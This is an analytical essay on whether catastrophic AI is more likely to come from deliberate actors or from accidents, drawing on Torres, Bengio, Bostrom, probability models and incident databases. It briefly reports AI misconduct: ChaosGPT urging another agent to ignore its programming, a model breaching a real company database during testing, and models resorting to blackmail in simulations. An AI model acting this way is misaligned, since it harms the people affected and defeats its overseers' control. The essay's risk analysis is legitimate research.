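The same point weakens Caplan's prediction that governments will create "un-nice" AIs on purpose. A government that builds such an AI wants it to be un-nice to other people but still follow the government's orders, so the prediction is mostly about misuse.

Some people argue that nobody has a reason to build an uncontrollable AI. They say an army gains nothing from a weapon that might attack it, and a dictator would not want a rival smarter than himself. They expect militaries to work on control as they automate, much as trading firms gave their programs more freedom but kept a way to switch them off.

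The usual reply is that competition will push people into building dangerous AI anyway. Hendrycks and colleagues imagine leaders who see a 10% chance of losing control of superhuman AI weapons and a 99% chance of losing a war without them. Leaders who think defeat would destroy their nation might well accept the 10% risk. In a longer story, officers on every side would prefer to keep people in charge of major decisions but don't trust their enemies to do the same. They hand over one decision after another to AI, until a false alarm starts a war that ends before anyone understands how it began.

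A 2014 leak revealed that the US National Security Agency was developing MonsterMind, a system to detect and block cyberattacks automatically, and there were suggestions that it might later strike back automatically too. Richard Danzig, a former US Secretary of the Navy, expects the American security establishment to "lose control of what it creates" several times.

The reply gives a convincing reason to worry, but it describes an accident. Every leader in these stories would accept a perfect method of control if it had no drawbacks. The argument about motive is therefore roughly right about states and companies, but it gives little comfort because they can lose control of a system without wanting to.

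A state that wants a deterrent may be the one exception. A system that retaliates automatically is a better deterrent if the enemy can't switch it off, and a state might decide that the surest way to prevent that is to build a system nobody can switch off. The state would then want an AI beyond anyone's control, even though it hoped the AI would never act.

### People who want everybody dead

The philosopher Émile Torres has written most about who would want to destroy the world. In *Agential Risks*, Torres (2016) asks who would press a doomsday button if every person on Earth had one. Someone who wants human extinction has to accept their own death and also want everyone else's. This rules out most of the people we usually fear. North Korea and al-Qaeda want to change humanity, and suicide bombers die for a group they want to survive. In *Who would destroy the world?*, Torres (2016) gives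 the example of the Irish Republican Army, which wanted to reclaim Northern Ireland and could not have done so by causing human extinction.

Torres finds four kinds of people who might press the button:

- Apocalyptic believers, who think that the world must end before it can be saved.
- Radical environmentalists who conclude that the biosphere would be better off without us. In 2010 James Lee took hostages at the Discovery Channel's building while demanding that people stop having children.
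- Negative utilitarians, who think that morality is about minimizing suffering. The philosopher R. N. Smart noted in 1958 that this seems to recommend killing everyone painlessly, since the dead don't suffer.
- Lone killers with a private grievance, such as the two teenagers who attacked Columbine High School in 1999.

The historical record is mildly reassuring about groups. Torres found no notable sect that had combined mass suicide with an attempt to kill everyone else. Thirty-nine members of Heaven's Gate killed themselves in 1997 but attacked nobody. Aum Shinrikyo released sarin in the Tokyo subway in 1995 to help bring on the apocalypse, but expected its members to be among the survivors.

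It isn't always clear what a group wants, though. In one of the two articles, Torres uses the Islamic State as an example of terrorists who need the world to continue because they want to rule the Middle East. The other article lists the group among apocalyptic movements that have advocated something like killing everyone. Both descriptions have some basis in what the group has said, and which one applies depends on how literally its leaders take their prophecies.

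People can also believe that human extinction would be good without wanting to kill anyone. Torres (2025), in *If Artificial Superintelligence Were to Cause Our Extinction*, treats such "pro-extinctionist" views as one of three main positions in the ethics of extinction. The Voluntary Human Extinction Movement, for example, thinks the planet would be better off without us but rejects violence and coercion.

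Lone killers are the most worrying, and Torres thinks they are probably the largest category. Torres also thinks the Columbine killers would plausibly have pressed the button. This is a guess, but it has some basis, since they wanted to kill a great many people and expected to die.

Someone could press a button in a moment of rage, but building a powerful AI takes money, skill and probably years, and most people's rage doesn't last that long. Some killers do plan ahead (the two at Columbine made 99 improvised explosives), but the more work is involved, the fewer people have enough motive to do it. Easier access would therefore increase the danger both by giving more people the means and by making weaker or briefer motives sufficient.

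Torres believes that far more people could cause such a catastrophe by mistake than would cause one on purpose. This is probably right, but Torres didn't count either group, and the comparison also depends on how likely each person is to cause one deliberately or by mistake.

### People who would let AI take over

Other people don't want to hurt anyone but think AI should replace us, or at least rule us. In a 2025 *Wall Street Journal* essay, David Price called one such camp the "cheerful apocalyptics". Landymore describes Price's findings in *Top AI Industry Figures Secretly Hoping AI Will Wipe Out Humankind*. Richard Sutton, a winner of the Turing Award, computer science's highest prize, compared making AI to having a child and asked whether a parent would want a button to turn the child off for doing the wrong thing. He thought humanity's end "would be OK" if we really were holding the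 universe back. Daniel Faggella, an entrepreneur, wants AI research to produce a "worthy successor" to humankind.

This camp has become more visible since then. Vox's *The people who actually want AI to replace humanity* (2026) reports on an invitation-only symposium about building such a successor. People from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and xAI attended. Not everyone there agreed. Brad Carson, a former member of Congress, told the audience that AI could be "just a tool for us".

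In October 2026 Elon Musk wrote that spreading superintelligence to the stars would be "a great success condition for a biological bootloader". (A bootloader is a small program that starts a bigger one.) *Would the Singularity Foment War?* (Torres, 2026) reports that many readers understood him to mean that machines should replace humans. They may be right, but the metaphor doesn't necessarily imply this, because a bootloader doesn't have to be deleted after it has run.

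Jaron Lanier, a pioneer of virtual reality, told Price that few people hold such beliefs but that they occupy "stations of great influence". If he is right, some of the people with a motive also have access. But approving of replacement is very different from being willing to release an AI that nobody has checked. Many people who hope for a posthuman future would strongly oppose an uncontrolled AI. Torres (2026), in *"AI Successionism" Is Dangerously Misleading*, argues that they want the posthumans to be transformed versions of themselves. They need an aligned AI to upload their minds, so an uncontrolled one would ruin their plans.

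A larger group would hand power to an AI they expect to be kind. Teslo (2026), in *Handing over humanity*, quotes an employee of a big AI company who expects an AI to rule us permanently. He said this was not his preferred outcome, but he could see no other and preferred it to everyone dying. Williams (2026), in *Dario Amodei disavowed AI handoverism. I don't believe him*, reports Teslo's estimate that 30–40% of the AI safety community supports such a handover. Amodei, who runs Anthropic, had just denied that he or his company supported it. Even if the estimate is several times too high, supporters of a handover must greatly outnumber people who want extinction.

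Whether believers in handing power to AI count as building dangerous AI on purpose depends on whether they would accept a perfect method of controlling it. An employee who is merely resigned to the handover presumably would, so if his company handed power to an AI that turned out to be cruel, he would have taken part in an accident. Someone who would refuse the method because he thinks people ought not to be in charge wants an AI beyond control. Yet if the AI turned out to be cruel, both would have misjudged its character, and better alignment would have prevented the harm in both cases. Any estimate of how likely people are to build dangerous AI on purpose should therefore state whether it includes believers in handover, because they could easily account for most of it.

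The same applies to users who become fond of a chatbot and want to free it, although they have less opportunity. A user who talks to a company's model over the internet cannot release it, because the model stays on the company's computers. An employee of the company might be able to, and so might anyone who has downloaded a model.

The economist James Miller has described a more selfish reason to release an AI. Someone who is dying, or on the losing side of a war, might release a system they know to be dangerous because even a small chance that it saves them is better than near-certain death. This can be rational for anyone who cares mainly about their own survival. Such a person would release the AI on purpose but would much prefer one that reliably followed orders, so any harm it caused would be a reckless accident. Most people will be close to death at some point, but few of them will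 have access to a powerful AI.

### Destruction may not need obedience

A would-be ruler has to solve alignment well enough to stay in charge, but someone who only wants destruction may not have to solve it at all. Hendrycks and colleagues argue that unleashing advanced AIs could cause mass destruction even if nobody told them to harm people. Pistono and Yampolskiy likewise think that being "neutral to our needs" is enough to make an AI this destructive. If they are right, the difficulty of alignment makes it harder for a would-be ruler to succeed but hardly protects us from people who want a disaster. Those people would be more likely than a would-be ruler to get the result they intended, though there are far fewer of them.

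However, an uncontrolled AI would not necessarily be destructive. Bengio thinks the danger is serious, but he concedes that a misaligned system only "may" cause harm and that nobody knows how severe the harm would be. A model that has learned ordinary decency from human writing might escape and do nothing very terrible. Someone who wanted it to cause destruction could try to train out the decency and train in a murderous aim. But giving an AI a particular aim that lasts is itself an alignment problem, and today's methods do not solve it reliably.

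Someone who wants to kill as many people as possible still has an advantage over a would-be dictator, because he can tolerate more mistakes. A dictator may lose everything if his AI disobeys him even 1% of the time. A person who wants mass death can accept an AI that misunderstands half of what he wanted, as long as it kills a lot of people.

How useful an uncontrolled AI would be to someone who wants mass destruction depends on the kind of destruction they want. *Maniacs, Misanthropes, and Omnicidal Terrorists* (Torres, 2023) distinguishes four aims: killing a large part of humanity, destroying civilization, setting off a worldwide war, and causing extinction. An uncontrolled AI would be a poor choice for many people with these aims. A radical environmentalist wants humans gone and the forests left standing, but an AI that takes our resources would probably take the forests too. Ted Kaczynski,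 the Unabomber, wanted to bring down technological civilization, and a world run by machines would be close to the opposite. A cult that expects its members to survive needs an AI that can tell them apart from everyone else.

Torres thinks negative utilitarians would avoid any weapon that might leave people alive and suffering. An AI with unknown aims might keep people alive in misery or create new minds that suffer, so a careful negative utilitarian ought to fear it.

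So the advantage mainly helps people who would welcome almost any disaster, and lone killers are the clearest example. It also helps people who want AI to be free, because they get what they want as soon as nobody can control the system. Whether a catastrophe follows depends on what the AI then does.

### Who can get a capable system

ChaosGPT, the 2023 agent with orders to destroy humanity, is an example of somebody having a motive, or pretending to, without a capable system. The Decoder's *ChaosGPT is the first public attempt to destroy humanity with AI* describes it as a modified copy of Auto-GPT, a program that lets a language model prompt itself repeatedly. Its creator called it a "destructive, power-hungry, manipulative AI" and let it run continuously. It could browse the web, read and save files, run code and consult other AI agents.

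ChaosGPT first searched Google for the most destructive weapon and found the Tsar Bomba, the enormous bomb the Soviet Union tested in 1961. It then generated text saying that it would need more power to get one, and that the best way to gain power was to manipulate people on Twitter, within the law. According to Futurism, ChaosGPT also tried to enlist another agent, running on GPT-3.5, which replied that it stood for peace. ChaosGPT told the agent to ignore its programming, but this didn't work, and ChaosGPT went back to searching Google.

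Accounts differ on whether ChaosGPT ran on GPT-3.5 or GPT-4, but neither model was nearly capable enough to carry out the order. The operator's motive is less clear, since the setup cost little, the operator showed the results on YouTube, and it may have been a joke. But the episode does show that somebody will give such an order almost as soon as it is possible, if only to see what happens, and an AI could act on it whether or not that person was serious.

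The models of 2026 can do some of what ChaosGPT could not. Claude Mythos 5 got into a real company's database while its testers thought it was in a simulation. But a lone actor can't build a system like that, because the most capable models cost a great deal to develop. A handful of companies own them, and most people can use them only through those companies, which can refuse a request or close an account. Someone who wanted to use such a model for destruction would have to steal it or work for one of the companies.

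Open-weight models are easier to get, because their developers publish the trained model for anyone to download and alter. The best of them are some months behind the most advanced models. If that gap lasts, anyone with enough computing power could have an AI capable of causing a catastrophe some months after a company first builds one. Governments or developers might stop publication before then, but they can't recall a model that thousands of people have already downloaded.

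Running a model of a given ability is also becoming much cheaper. Bengio warned in 2023 that if hardware prices kept falling and open-source developers kept working, any hacker would probably be able to download a model and give it their own orders, even genocidal ones. Training a new frontier model still costs far more than a private person can afford, but someone who downloads an existing model pays only to run it and perhaps alter it.

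The first organizations able to build a dangerous AI will probably be the leading companies, and few people there want a catastrophe. An accident at one of them could therefore happen months or years before a lone killer gets the chance to build such an AI on purpose. The main exceptions are insiders and thieves, who don't have to wait for anyone to publish a model.

### One person who declines to be safe

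Bengio argued in 2023 that finding a reliable way to make AI safe would not be enough. A safe design protects us only from the AIs that people build with it, and once instructions for building a very powerful AI are public, somebody can leave out the safety measures. It would take only "one or a few genocidal humans" to do this. He thinks that anger, hatred and psychotic episodes already drive some people to violence, but that the harm is limited because such people are fairly rare and usually lack the means to kill on a huge scale. Public instructions would give them the means. A nuclear bomb requires a great deal of money and expertise and destroys one city, whereas an AI might take orders in plain English and have no such limit on what it could destroy.

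The point about alignment research is hard to dispute, because solving a technical problem does not make everybody use the solution. But the argument assumes that people who want to misuse the recipe can get it, and that nobody can stop the AI they build. Bengio says only that such an AI could be built, and does not predict that it will be.

The second assumption is the weaker one. If safe methods work, most powerful AIs will probably be safe, and their owners will have more computers and an earlier start than a lone killer. Those AIs could look for the dangerous one and help people defend themselves. This might fail if attack is much easier than defense. Hendrycks and colleagues think the attacker has the advantage with engineered diseases, but nobody knows which side would have it in a fight between AIs.

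Ordinary precautions could also stop an attempt before it succeeds. Hendrycks and colleagues recommend that companies offer dangerous abilities only through controlled online services, check who their customers are and watch for unusual use. Governments could restrict the sale of advanced chips. None of this is foolproof. Bengio points out that users found ways around ChatGPT's restrictions within months, and a company can't monitor a model that runs on someone else's machine. Pistono and Yampolskiy had mixed feelings about publishing AI code because it lets more people find and fix faults, but also lets people who could never have built the system turn it into something malevolent.

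Bengio's argument also applies when nobody intends harm. A company might leave out the safe part because it is slow or expensive, or because the managers don't believe in the danger. Any resulting catastrophe would be an accident, and such companies are surely more common than genocidal programmers. As safe methods get cheaper and easier, careless companies will have less reason to skip them, but someone who wants a catastrophe will still skip them. Progress on alignment should therefore reduce accidents much more than deliberate attempts, so the latter would make up a larger share of the remaining danger.

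Bengio suggests reducing the number of genocidal people by reducing poverty and injustice, improving education, and providing mental health care to everyone who needs it. He rejects a world government that watches every citizen, because he expects it to put staying in power ahead of preventing disasters. Torres mentions proposals to use drugs or genetic engineering to make people more empathetic, but sees no sign that kinder people make fewer mistakes.

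## How the number of actors changes the comparison

Bengio worries that a single genocidal person would be enough to make a dangerous AI. As more people become able to build or alter a powerful AI, it becomes more likely that one of them is genocidal, but also that one of them makes a terrible mistake.

The usual calculation starts from the *per-actor rate*, the chance that one actor produces a dangerous AI in a given period, such as a year. If that chance is p, the actor gets through the year safely with probability 1 − p. If there are N actors who don't affect each other, all of them get through safely with probability (1 − p)^N. The chance that at least one of them produces a dangerous AI is whatever remains:

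1 − (1 − p)^N

Nobody has measured p for AI, so any numbers used in this formula are only illustrations. Suppose five companies each have a 5% chance of an accident in a given year. The chance of at least one accident is then 1 − 0.95^5, or about 23%. Now suppose 100,000 people can get a capable system, and each has a 1 in 10,000 chance of making a dangerous AI on purpose. The chance that at least one of them does is about 99.995%, and the expected number is ten.

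It is tempting to conclude that intent is the bigger danger. But each company in this example is 500 times likelier to have an accident than each person is to act on purpose. The second result is higher only because it has 20,000 times as many actors. The 100,000 people could have accidents too, and the five companies could employ a saboteur. With the same invented rates and the same number of actors on both sides, the results look very different:

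| Actors | At least one accident (5% each) | At least one deliberate case (1 in 10,000 each) |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | 23% | 0.05% |
| 100 | 99.4% | 1% |
| 100,000 | Practically certain | 99.995% |

Both chances in the bottom row are close to 100%, even though the expected numbers are 5,000 accidents and only ten deliberate cases.

If nobody can reverse the first catastrophe, what matters is which kind comes first. Call the per-actor rate a for accidents and d for intent, and assume that both are small and stay constant. Now divide the year into moments so short that at most one catastrophe can happen in each. In any given moment, the chance of an accident somewhere is proportional to N × a, and the chance of a deliberate catastrophe is proportional to N × d. If something does happen, the probability that it is an accident is Na/(Na + Nd). The N cancels, leaving

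a/(a + d)

With the rates in the table, the first catastrophe is an accident 99.8% of the time, whether there are five actors or 100,000. Adding actors only makes it happen sooner. The average wait is 1/(N(a + d)), which is about four years for five actors and less than two hours for 100,000. The second figure is absurd, so if 100,000 people ever have such systems for long, the accident rate must by then be far below 5%.

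### What does change the shares

If every developer adopts a safety method that cuts a from 5% to 1 in 100,000 and leaves d at 1 in 10,000, accidents go from being 500 times as likely as deliberate cases to a tenth as likely. *Against racing to AGI* (2025) points out that even if people prevent catastrophic misuse for years, it could still happen when the technology or the actors change.

Total risk can fall even as the share from deliberate acts rises. With five companies, the same method would reduce the yearly chance of any catastrophe from about 23% to about 1 in 1,800. With 100,000 actors, it would not be nearly enough, because we would still expect one accident and ten deliberate cases a year.

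The result also depends on everybody using the method. If one actor in a hundred skips it and keeps the old 5% accident rate, the average accident rate is about 1 in 2,000, and dangerous AI is again five times as likely to be made by accident as on purpose. So even with an excellent safety method, accidents remain the main danger unless almost everyone is careful and patient enough to use it.

New actors can also differ from the old ones, in which case the comparison is between the sum of everyone's accident rates and the sum of everyone's rates of intent. Suppose the five companies are joined by 100,000 people who download a published model, each with a 1 in 10,000 rate of intent. About 91% of the danger is still accidental if each downloader has a 1 in 1,000 chance of a catastrophic accident, but only 11% if the chance is 1 in 100,000. Downloaders have no safety team and nobody has screened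 them, which should raise both rates. But most of them would use the model for ordinary work and never train anything more dangerous, and nobody knows which of these matters more.

The five companies also have a head start. If they have powerful systems for two years before anyone else does, and each company has a 5% chance of an accident per year, there is a 40% chance of an accident before the systems are published for others to download. Even if a deliberate catastrophe were certain after publication, an accident would still come first in 40% of cases.

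A defense may work better against accidents than against deliberate acts, or the reverse. Background checks mostly catch people with bad motives, and testing mostly catches unintended faults. A shutdown switch might stop an accident, but a saboteur would disable it first.

The number of attempts each actor makes also matters. *Quantitative AI risk assessment*, which describes models of AI-assisted cyberattacks, splits the frequency of attacks into the number of actors and the attempts each one makes, because AI could increase either. Similarly, a person who fails to create a dangerous AI may try again, and a company that deploys twenty systems a year has twenty chances of an accident. Cheaper computing would probably increase both deliberate attempts and deployments.

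### One insider or a whole group

A company's rate of intent depends on how many of its people have to cooperate, since they may want different things. Suppose each member of a group of m people independently has a chance q of wanting a dangerous AI and being willing to act on it. If everybody has to agree, the chance that the group acts is q^m. If any one of them can act alone, it is 1 − (1 − q)^m.

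Suppose that q is 1 in 10,000 per year. The chance that two particular people would both be willing is then 1 in 100 million. But in a company where 1,000 employees could each release a dangerous AI alone, the chance that at least one would is 9.5%. Compared with the invented 5% accident rate, intent would account for about two thirds of the danger, even though nobody would call the company malevolent. Requiring two people for every release would reduce the 9.5% to at most 0.5%, even if any two willing employees could find each other.

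Very few employees probably have that much access today. If 20 do, the chance falls to 0.2%, well below the accident rate. Still, the number of employees with access may affect the risk of dangerous AI being made on purpose more than the number of companies does.

Multiplying q by itself can also be badly wrong for groups that people join because they already agree. It implies that a murderous cult of ten members is almost impossible, yet Aum Shinrikyo had many more. Its members recruited and persuaded each other, so their wishes were not independent.

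Large groups do have trouble keeping secrets. *Medical disinformation and the unviable nature of COVID-19 conspiracy theories* uses a model in which each conspirator has a tiny chance per unit of time of exposing the plot, by accident or on purpose, and one leak is enough. By the same at-least-one formula as before, if 100 plotters each had a 1% chance of leaking in a year, the plot would have a 63% chance of coming out that year. A group big enough to build a powerful AI from scratch is therefore much easier to catch than a lone insider, if somebody acts on the leak.

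### Well-meaning people who misjudge the danger

Some people who add to the accident rate are neither careless nor selfish. *The Unilateralist's Curse and the Case for a Principle of Conformity* (Bostrom, Douglas and Sandberg, 2016) considers actions that any one of several people can take regardless of what the others think. In one example, twenty countries could each cool the planet by spraying particles into the air. Nineteen decide against it, but one thinks the benefits outweigh the drawbacks and goes ahead.

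"The Unilateralist's Curse and the Case for a Principle of Conformity" describes a model in which everybody wants the best for everyone. Each person estimates the value of an action, with some random error, and acts if the estimate is positive. Suppose the true value is −1 and the errors follow a bell curve with a standard deviation of 1. Each person then has a 16% chance of wrongly thinking the action is good. With four people, the chance that somebody goes ahead is about 50%, and with twenty it is 97%. This effect is called the *unilateralist's curse*, and it can occur even if the average estimate is accurate, because the most optimistic estimate determines whether anyone acts.

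Australia's rabbits are a real example. Many people could have introduced wild rabbits there, and in 1859 a landowner named Thomas Austin did, thinking a few "could do little harm". They multiplied and destroyed large areas of farmland.

An AI company that publishes a dangerous model because it wrongly believes the model is harmless would be in much the same position. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (2026) applies the curse to advanced AI and warns that the least cautious developer may determine the outcome. It cites a 2020 study that found 72 AGI research programs in 37 countries, several of them run by people who dismissed safety concerns. That count is old, and most of those programs probably never came close to building a dangerous AI, so 72 would be a poor choice for N.

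The curse is weaker when the danger is obvious. If the true value of the action is −3 instead of −1, each person has about a 1 in 740 chance of mistaking it for beneficial, and the chance that at least one of five people does so is 0.7%. Clear evidence of danger should therefore make well-meaning people much less likely to release an AI, but it would not discourage someone who wants a catastrophe and might even attract them.

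Competition has the opposite effect. If having more companies makes the race fiercer and leads them to cut more corners, the accident rate rises with N instead of staying constant, and so does the accidental share. Racing also encourages secrecy, as *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* notes. Secrecy makes it harder for an optimistic developer to learn that everyone else has considered the same idea and rejected it.

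Bostrom and colleagues suggest several remedies. A person who knows that others have held back can demand a bigger expected benefit before acting. In a version of the model where good and bad actions are equally common, two people should each require an estimate above 0.54, and four people should each require at least 1. People can also hold a vote, or imagine how a vote would go and follow the result. In 1974 a large group of American microbiologists agreed to pause research on recombinant DNA until they could discuss its safety, and the pause held until they agreed on guidelines the next year. These remedies work only on people who care about the common good, so they would reduce accidents but wouldn't stop someone who intends to kill.

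*The Unilateralist's "Curse" Is Mostly Good* argues that acting without everyone's consent has usually been beneficial. Bostrom and colleagues accept that this may be true of the past, but point out that people may remember the successes better than the failures. One success was Daniel Ellsberg's leak of the Pentagon Papers, which revealed how badly the Vietnam War was going, although most people with access to the papers presumably thought he shouldn't leak them. The paper's argument is less convincing for AI, because one irreversible catastrophe could outweigh many useful acts of defiance.

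The unilateralist's curse mostly makes accidents more likely, but it can also make deliberate cases more likely. A typical example is someone who frees an AI because they wrongly believe it is kind.

### A large population contains some who would destroy

In *The Vulnerable World Hypothesis* (2019), Bostrom asks what would have happened if anyone could make a nuclear bomb from glass, metal and a battery. He thinks many cities would not have survived. Any randomly chosen person has a small chance of wanting to destroy a city, out of hatred, revenge, greed, delusion or curiosity, so in a large enough population some people almost certainly will want to. He calls those who would destroy civilization even at great cost to themselves the "apocalyptic residual".

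The more damage a weapon does, the harder it can be to make and still threaten civilization. If a team of five needed a year to build one small nuclear bomb, most cities would probably survive. A dangerous AI is more like a germ that kills billions. If the same team could make such a germ in a year, Bostrom thinks civilization would probably end within a few years, because only one team would have to succeed.

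Sotos (2017), in *Biotechnology and the lifetime of technical civilizations*, used this kind of reasoning to model how long a civilization lasts. With assumptions about human psychology that he considers optimistic, he found a median lifetime of decades to centuries. *On the Unimportance of Superintelligence* (2021) gives some examples. About 180,000 people wrote five or more papers on genetic techniques between 2008 and 2015. If each had a one-in-a-million chance per year of creating a plague that ends civilization, the median survival time would be 3.8 years. If only the 2,755 people and families with a billion dollars could create one, each with the same chance, it would be 251 years.

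The arithmetic behind these results is correct, but the one-in-a-million rate is a guess, and a rate ten times lower would turn 3.8 years into 38. In a reply to Bostrom also called *Vulnerable World Hypothesis*, Robin Hanson doubts that technology is steadily making small groups more destructive. He had not seen a data series showing this trend for guns, bombs, poison, germs or computer hacking. That is a reasonable objection to the idea that the world has been getting more vulnerable for decades, but it doesn't rule out a sudden change when a particular technology becomes available.

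The step from a small individual chance to a near-certainty is sound if the chances are independent and N is large enough. In that case, modestly reducing the number of people who want to cause a catastrophe barely lowers the risk. If we expect ten people to deliberately cause a catastrophe in a year, halving the number of willing people reduces the expected number to five, but the chance of at least one catastrophe falls only from 99.995% to 99.3%. In a world where everyone could build a dangerous AI, Bengio's hope of reducing hatred through education and mental health care would have to succeed almost completely to make much difference.

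But Bostrom's argument only shows that d is above zero. Whether intent is more likely than accident also depends on a, and a population with a few murderers also has many people who make mistakes. If nuclear bombs were easy to make, people would be more likely to make them on purpose than by accident, because the parts have to be assembled in a particular way and few people would do that by mistake. A powerful AI, by contrast, would have many ordinary uses, and some of them could go wrong.

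### How many steps stand in the way

A large number of potential attackers doesn't add much risk if hardly any of them can carry out an attack. Sandberg and Nelson (2020), in *Who Should We Fear More*, modeled biological threats as a chain of steps an actor must complete, from the first idea to the release. In their model, an actor's chance of completing each step rises with its power along an S-shaped curve. Power follows a power law, so a few actors have an enormous amount and most have very little.

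In this model, if a catastrophe happens, a powerful actor probably caused it, even though weak actors are far more common. As the number of steps falls, weak actors can quickly become the more likely cause. When some steps are harder than others, the hardest one limits actors the most.

A simpler calculation shows why. Suppose ten strong actors and 100,000 weak ones all try, and a strong actor has a 90% chance of completing each step while a weak one has a 10% chance. With six steps, we should expect about five successes among the strong actors and 0.1 among the weak ones. With two steps, the expected numbers are about eight and 1,000.

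Montague (2023), in *Towards a Grand Unified Threat Model of Biotechnology*, says Sandberg and Nelson found that the many weak actors pose most of the danger, but they claim this in their abstract only for shorter chains. Montague himself argues that one step is much harder than all the others. Nobody can calculate how a new germ will spread among real people, so its makers have to test and adjust it in something close to the real world. He thinks this is tens of thousands to tens of millions of times harder than the earlier steps. If he is right, only a rich organization that means to do harm could make a truly new and catastrophic germ, not lone attackers or well-meaning scientists.

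According to almauroni's *The Continued Overreaction to AI and Biotech*, Nelson and Rebecca Hersman have since argued that AI companies' focus on the lone attacker leaves threats from states and terrorist groups "dangerously under-examined". But growth in the number of capable individuals can still matter a great deal. In a model from *Dual Use AI Capabilities and the Risk of Bioterrorism*, by the research organization GovAI, the yearly chance that a lone attacker starts an epidemic rises from 0.15% to 1% when more people become capable of it.

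The hardest step in making dangerous AI is probably training a highly capable model, and companies do that for ordinary commercial reasons. For biology, by contrast, *How I think about catastrophic biological risk part II* estimates that well-intentioned accidents account for only about 5% of the risk of a germ that kills a large part of humanity, on the view that making such a germ takes malice and careful tuning. An AI company wants a system that is good at planning, persuasion and programming, and these skills would also make an uncontrolled system more dangerous.

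While companies keep their best models to themselves, strong actors account for most of the risk of dangerous AI, both accidental and deliberate. When a company publishes a capable model, it completes the hardest step for everyone who downloads it. They might then only need to remove the safety training, give the model an aim and let it run. In Sandberg and Nelson's analysis, weak actors pose more risk than strong ones when so few steps remain.

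### When everyone makes the same mistake

All of these calculations treat actors as independent, but AI developers are not. In 1954 American scientists calculated that the Castle Bravo hydrogen bomb would yield 6 megatons. It yielded 15, because one form of lithium that they had assumed would not contribute to the explosion did. Bostrom says we were lucky that the error was in this calculation and not in an earlier one, which showed that a nuclear explosion would not ignite the atmosphere. If ten laboratories had relied on the same wrong assumption about lithium, checking with each other would not have helped.

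Suppose that five AI companies all use the same training method, and that there is a 5% chance the method has a flaw that would make every company's system dangerous. Since either all of the systems fail or none does, the chance of at least one accident is also 5%. It would be about 23% if each company had an independent 5% risk. With 100,000 actors using the same method, the chance of an accident would still be 5%.

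The rule that N doesn't affect the shares fails if people's wishes remain independent but their technical mistakes are shared. Adding actors then makes a deliberate catastrophe more likely without changing the chance of an accident. At the invented rates, the yearly chance of a deliberate catastrophe rises from 0.05% with five actors to 99.995% with 100,000, while the chance of an accident from a shared flaw stays at 5%. The comparison between a few accident-prone companies and a vast number of possible murderers is therefore more accurate if everybody's AI has the same strengths and weaknesses.

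The risks of accidents at different companies are probably partly shared and partly independent. Leading companies use similar methods, and in the 2025 office simulations several companies' models turned to blackmail. But companies also differ in their staff, data and levels of caution, and many accidents would come from local errors such as the misconfigured internet connection in Anthropic's tests. More actors would mean more chances for such errors.

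Shared flaws are also a problem inside a single company that relies on several safeguards. If three safeguards each miss 10% of dangerous systems, and their mistakes are independent, all three miss one dangerous system in a thousand. If all three miss the same systems, they miss one in ten. *AI Alignment Strategies from a Risk Perspective* (2025) compares seven alignment techniques with seven ways they could fail, to see how much the failures overlap. If the overlap is large, each company's accident rate is higher than you would expect from its number of safeguards.

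Deliberate attempts aren't fully independent of each other either. Killers imitate each other, and Bostrom expects the idea of destroying a city to become more familiar after someone has done it. People who download the same model would also face the same obstacles. Nearly all of them will fail if the model's good behavior turns out to be very hard to remove, but many could succeed in the same week if someone publishes an easy way to remove it.

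## What records, surveys and comparable dangers show

Those calculations used invented rates of accident and intent. No real rates exist, because nobody has ever made a dangerous AI. People have instead counted the risks experts write about and the smaller harms AI has already done, and asked researchers what they expect. There are also older dangers to compare, such as germs and aircraft, where accidents and deliberate attacks have both happened many times.

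### Risks that people have written down

The MIT AI Risk Repository is a public database of risks collected from other people's lists. *The AI Risk Repository* (Slattery, Saeri and colleagues, 2026) describes the March 2026 version, which has 1,725 risks from 74 documents. To sort the risks by cause, the team revised Yampolskiy's matrix until it fitted what they had found. The revised matrix classifies risks by whether a person or an AI caused the harm, whether the harm was intentional, and whether it arose before or after the AI went into use. Of the 1,480 risks described in enough detail to classify, 35% were intentional, 35% were unintentional, and 30% were unclear or could be either.

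These figures count descriptions of risks, so they don't show that accident and intent are equally likely. Each description has the same weight, whether the risk is plagiarism or a pandemic. A document that lists five kinds of fraud adds five intentional risks, while one that mentions human extinction once adds one. The repository has no figures for how likely or severe any of the risks are.

The coding rules also differ from the definitions used here. A harm was "intentional" if it was an expected outcome of pursuing a goal, and the goal could be an AI's. So harm from an AI that deceives its makers to gain power could count as intentional, even though it belongs to the accidental route here if the makers never wanted the AI to do that. One reviewer coded each risk, discussed some with the team, and followed the document's wording instead of guessing what its authors meant.

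Of the 35% that are intentional, about 23 points come from people, about 8 from AI systems, and the rest from mixed or unclear causes. Moving the 8 points to the accidental side would change the tie to 27% intentional and 43% accidental. That probably goes too far, since people may have built some of those AIs to do harm. But if changing one definition can turn the tie into a clear lead for accidents, the tie is good evidence only about how people write lists.

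### Harms that have already happened

The AI Incident Database collects public reports of harm involving AI, mostly from the press. By March 2026 it had 5,499 reports of 1,366 incidents, according to *Cyber Threat Intelligence for Artificial Intelligence Systems* (2026). Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* (2026) gives totals of 362 incidents for 2025 and 233 for 2024.

The MIT AI Risk Repository also has an incident tracker, in which a language model sorts these incidents by the same causes as the written risks. The model labeled about half of them intentional, and the repository's timeline shows that share rising every year from 2021 to 2025. Malicious actors are the largest category, and the vast majority of their incidents are fraud, scams or manipulation of particular people. The most common purpose of the AI systems involved is making deepfake videos. TechRound (2026) reports on a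 review by the news site Cybernews in which deepfakes accounted for 179 of 346 incidents from 2025.

The labels for intent are probably fairly reliable. The MIT AI Risk Repository's *AI Incident Tracker June 2026 Update* (2026) describes a test in which two experts separately classified ten incidents and then settled their differences. On questions of cause, all eight language models tested matched the settled answers better than the experts had matched each other. Severity was harder to classify, and the experts' agreement on it was only 0.31, on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect. Ten incidents is a tiny sample, but if experts can't agree on how bad an incident was, it will be hard to tell from these records whether worse harms are more often deliberate.

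A larger collection at first looks even more lopsided toward malicious use. *Whose Risks Count?* (Allmendinger, Bogucka and colleagues, 2026) used language models to classify 9,001 incidents from three databases, covering January 2016 to early September 2026. Malicious use made up 43% and failures of AI safety 13%. In close cases, the classification depended on who drove the harm. An incident counted as malicious use if a person deliberately used AI to hurt someone, and as a safety failure or misinformation if the system went wrong by itself. The remaining incidents include discrimination, invasions of privacy and lost jobs, which are harder to classify as deliberate or accidental. If they are left out, malicious use accounts for 77% of incidents.

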